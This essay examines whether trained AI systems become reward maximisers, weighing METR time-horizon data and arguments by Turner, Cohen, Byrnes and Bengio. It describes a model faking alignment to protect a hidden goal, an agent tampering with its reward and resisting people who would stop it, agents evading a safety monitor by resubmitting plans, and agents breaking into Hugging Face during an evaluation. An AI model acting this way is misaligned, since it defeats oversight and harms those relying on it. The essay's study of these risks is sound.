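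This simple model supports part of each side's case. Turner is right that selection for reward doesn't by itself favour seeking it, since any aim that leads to the same behaviour in training does equally well. His critics are right that seeking reward gains an advantage as soon as training rewards something other than the intended task, which is bound to happen somewhere in a large collection of automatically checked tasks. The result also depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, and therefore on pretraining. Pretraining text that made it ten times rarer would delay its rise by about 36 rounds when one test in ten is faulty.

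The calculation leaves out a lot. A network doesn't contain a fixed list of competing motives, and an update that strengthens one may change the others. A habit of exploiting one kind of faulty test would earn the same extra reward as a general goal of getting high scores, and might be easier to learn. A wide variety of faulty tests would favour the general goal, because it covers all of them. The hardest case to detect is a model that has a goal unrelated to its tasks but seeks high reward during training so that training doesn't change that goal. It would get the same scores as a model that seeks reward for its own sake, and would behave differently only once it believed that its training was over.

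## What follows for forecasts of AI capability and risk

People draw two different forecasts from how language models learn. One is that models will stay poor at long tasks, because their training text rarely shows anyone carrying out such a task from start to finish. The other is that advanced AI will be a reward maximiser and will therefore seek power and resist correction. The evidence so far supports some premises of each forecast better than others.

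### The argument that models will be poor at long tasks

The capability argument assumes that pretraining text contains few complete action sequences and that models learn only what their data shows. If both are true, a model should do badly at anything that takes a person many hours, because its training data rarely shows such work being done.

The first premise is right about web text, but developers now add billions of tokens of agent logs to it. The second premise is too strong. The Othello model learned to track a board that its training text never showed, and the Countdown models solved a few problems that none of the programs they learned from had solved.

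A model might also carry out a long task as a series of short steps, each of which it has seen many times. If it becomes more reliable at each step, it can go from almost always failing the whole task to often succeeding, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task, even if it has seen no more long tasks than before.

### Training with reward from the start

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) defend a more careful version of the second premise. They call most internet text passive data, because it contains the results of people's reasoning without the reasoning itself. A model that sees only "3 × 4 = 12" may memorise the answer without seeing a method, such as the one shown in "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12". They suspect that next-token prediction on passive data leaves a model with habits that later reinforcement learning can't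 easily undo, so they propose reinforcement learning from the start of pretraining.

Researchers tested six models on easy problems in two obscure programming languages to separate reasoning from knowledge. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. In Befunge, the program is a grid of symbols that the computer can read in any direction. The prompt gave the full rules of the language and some explained examples. The table shows the percentage of correct programs, with ten examples in the prompt for the printing tasks.

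| Model | Brainf\*\*k: print two letters | Sort five items | Copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Fibonacci numbers | Factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

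The models could presumably have sorted five items in Python, so they had trouble applying a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. OpenAI's o1, which had much more reinforcement learning than the others, did far better in Brainf\*\*k but no better in Befunge. Its lead in Brainf\*\*k suggests that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning even after ordinary pretraining, which is some evidence against the view that pretraining traps a model. All six models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. None was trained on reward from the start, so the test can't show that such training would help.

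Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Go, on a 9×9 board. A program trained by reinforcement learning alone won every game against one that had only copied the games of 100 top players. It also beat programs that had copied those players and then gone through reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the copied policy. It won 66% of games when the penalty's weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5. The penalty therefore explains much of the difference, and Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same standard of play.

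In a third experiment, a small Qwen model had to identify vectors at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on bare answers and then used reinforcement learning, it got 100% of the training problems right but only 80% of the new ones. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately, so it produced no reasoning for the reward to reinforce. This is good evidence that the wrong demonstrations can impair later learning. But both versions started from a model pretrained on next-token prediction, and the one without the fine-tuning learned readily from reward.

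Teaching a language model by reward alone would also be extremely hard. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in $10^{46}$, so the model would almost never get a reward to learn from. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use few symbols and moving to ordinary language later. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and that skill at the puzzles might not transfer.

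### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of performance on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the form

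$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person.

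In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and her forecast already looked too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

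That is about as much as those tests could measure. METR (2026) lists 228 tasks in the suite, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, and calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

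Outside researchers have also re-examined METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anything from 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

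None of these corrections is nearly enough to make the simple version of the capability argument sound. A model that could do only what ordinary web text shows from start to finish would not complete half of a set of software tasks that take experts most of a working day.

However, the tasks are cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The human experts also lack the background of someone already on the project, so they take longer than an insider would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79%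 for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a 16-hour horizon on OpenAI's. But OpenAI's own figures also rose quickly, so they are a reason to expect slower progress on long tasks rather than a lasting inability to do them.

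METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

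### Why success after reinforcement learning leaves pretraining uncertain

The recent models that METR measures have been through reinforcement learning, and their developers may have trained them on agent logs before that. Their success at long tasks refutes the forecast that language models in general will be poor at them. Because of this additional training, it does not refute the narrower claim that pretraining on ordinary text would leave models poor at long tasks.

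This is again the dispute over whether training amplifies existing abilities or creates new ones, and measuring a time horizon can't resolve it. METR normally runs each task six times, so a base model that could complete an eight-hour task once in 100,000 attempts would almost certainly get the same score as a model that could never complete it.

The timing of progress suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a lot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning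 takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. But models, data and the software around them also improved over this period, so the timing alone can't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

Of the four senses of "reward maximiser", the capability argument concerns goal-directed behaviour. The argument is that the goal "finish the task" won't be a good guide to what a model trained on text does over many hours. It doesn't depend on whether the training objective can be written as a reward or whether some reward fits the model, since both are true even of models that can't do anything useful.

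The most direct test would give a base model trained without agent logs a prompt and tools for working on long tasks, and let it attempt each task thousands of times. If it sometimes finished tasks that take people a day, the case that pretraining lacks the necessary information would be much weaker. If it never succeeded but an otherwise identical model trained on logs did, the case would be stronger. Progress on long tasks that no program can score is better evidence for forecasts about products. If models keep improving at software but still can't design a useful evaluation after several more generations, the argument will look right in a narrower form, in which models fall behind where people haven't recorded the work and developers can't reward the result.

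### The argument that reward maximisers will seek power

The risk argument matters most if very capable AI is coming soon, and some forecasters now think it is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also quotes Cotra's view that if AI enters a feedback loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems could easily overpower human civilization. Most people who take such risks seriously still expect them to be a few years away and not inevitable. One cause of the alarm was a METR report that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

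Cotra's forecast is about the capabilities of future AI systems. The risk argument is meant to explain why those systems would use their capabilities to seek power and resist correction. Its premises are that reward maximisers tend to do both, and that advanced AI will be a reward maximiser.

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues for the first premise in detail. In its main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what produces reward, and everything it has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front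 of the camera.

The test is probably worth making. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent expects to run for another 10,000 steps, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If that hypothesis is correct, the card adds 0.4 per step, so the expected gain from testing is about 40 points ($0.01 \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000$), while the test takes at most a step or so of useful work. Once the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to keep the card in place for as long as possible. People might remove it, so the agent benefits from stopping them, and it can always use more resources to make an interruption slightly less likely.

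The conclusion assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, does not start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, and can defeat the people who try to stop it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes related ways for an agent to interfere with its reward, such as rewriting the program that computes it or influencing the people whose feedback trains that program. There is a real precedent from 1954, when researchers increased a rat's "reward" directly by putting an electrode into the pleasure centre of its brain.

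The premise is plausible for reward-seekers, meaning agents that plan to get reward, but false for as-if maximisers. For example, a model that outputs random strings is soft-optimal for its implied reward, but power would be of no use to it. Someone who argues from the fact that every language model is optimal for some reward to the conclusion about the camera is using "reward maximiser" in two different senses.

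### Human-like aims and Byrnes's reply

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a language model learns to act by copying human text. If its aims come from the people and characters in that text, they should mostly be ordinary human aims. The Assistant would then care about helping the user for much the same reasons a helpful person does, and would have no special interest in the reward that a training program computes.

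Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, accepts much of this for current language models but denies that it will apply to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He calls an AI ruthless if it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, without caring whether anyone lives or dies. He begins with an AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. It couldn't do this by acting at random, he argues, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.

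Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The first is imitative learning, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. Most people aren't ruthless, so a good imitation of them isn't either. The second is consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Such a search considers any available means, so if the objective is the user's happiness, drugging the user by force is one solution. Training can penalise only the lies that somebody detects, so an AI can avoid the penalty by getting better at lying. Byrnes points out that people who built reinforcement learning agents before the era of language models often saw them exploit flaws in their objectives.

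Byrnes argues that ASI needs consequentialism however it is developed. In his view, if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human data, and developers will eventually reach ASI with some other kind of AI. If someone does turn language models into ASI, they will do it by adding consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first outcome but thinks both lead to ruthlessness unless researchers discover how to prevent it.

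In the discussion below his post, Byrnes illustrates the limits of imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep and learn from. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. Byrnes argues that the choice would have to depend on results, and that human text would influence the models less as they learned more from their own discoveries.

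One weakness of this argument is that a consequentialist need not be ruthless. People search for actions that achieve their goals, and Byrnes himself says that social instincts make them less ruthless. A commenter asks why a model couldn't learn to imitate this combination, pursuing ambitious goals within the limits that a decent person would accept. The model could then judge new ideas by whether they work and whether they fit its values, and developers could keep training its character as it learned. It's uncertain how long this would last, because character training depends partly on human text, in which people who promise to be honest usually are, and it may stop working in a model that has moved far from that text.

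Byrnes also relies on the claim that current models get almost all their abilities from pretraining. He cites Yue and colleagues, though a later analysis by Yang makes their results less clear. If he is right, the mostly human-like conduct of today's models is no evidence about ASI, because a different process will produce ASI. But if ability at long tasks already depends heavily on reinforcement learning, today's agents are partly consequentialist in his sense, and the fact that they often act as the user intended is some evidence against ruthlessness by default. That evidence is limited, because pretraining on human text may still be restraining them.

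His argument could be correct even if no model ever becomes a reward-seeker. It requires only that an AI be goal-directed, meaning that a simple goal predicts what it will do in new situations, and that this goal concern outcomes and include no effective limits on the means.

### Predictors without goals

Developers could also try to make the second premise false by choosing what to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, but would not act in the world or imitate people. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilities for possible answers. If many web pages claimed that a certain diet cured cancer, a base model would tend to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI should instead try to explain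 why people wrote it, and could conclude that they were mistaken.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using Scientist AI to speed up research and to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a program would block the action if the probability was too high.

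The main doubt is whether the whole system would remain free of goals. A user can easily build an agent around a predictor, as with the earlier program that takes whichever action has the highest predicted return. A company that could make money this way would have a strong incentive to do so. Byrnes's argument about the sealed box raises a related difficulty. Scientific discovery involves choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and if developers reward a system for choices that lead to discoveries, they are training it to bring about outcomes.

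An agent supervised by the predictor could also get a harmful plan approved by trying repeatedly. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 5,000 different versions of a harmful plan has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding the predictor for accuracy that its own answers helped create, as in the bank-run example.

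These are difficulties in building and using such a system safely, and they don't show that prediction itself leads to a desire for power. The planning experiments and the coin-flip test on Claude's base model suggest that next-token prediction doesn't automatically produce one, though researchers have tested this only on fairly narrow tasks.

### Observations that would change the risk forecast

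Turner's test, in which a model must choose between what the grader rewards and what the user wants, is the most useful experiment for the version of the argument about reward-seekers. The second premise would become more likely if models chose what the grader rewards more often as reinforcement learning increased, including on kinds of task absent from their training. It would become less likely if the rate stayed near zero over much longer training, especially when the model had no reason to suspect a test.

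Real incidents are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A reward-seeker might do that, but so might a model that was trying to pass the evaluation without seeking reward itself.

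Testing Byrnes's version requires different evidence. Researchers could let agents work for months on a problem with little human precedent, train them on whatever they discover, and measure at intervals whether they still accept correction and avoid harmful shortcuts. If the agents made real discoveries and their conduct didn't deteriorate, that would count against the claim that such agents are ruthless by default. If their conduct worsened as a larger share of their training came from their own results, that would support his claim that the influence of human text fades.
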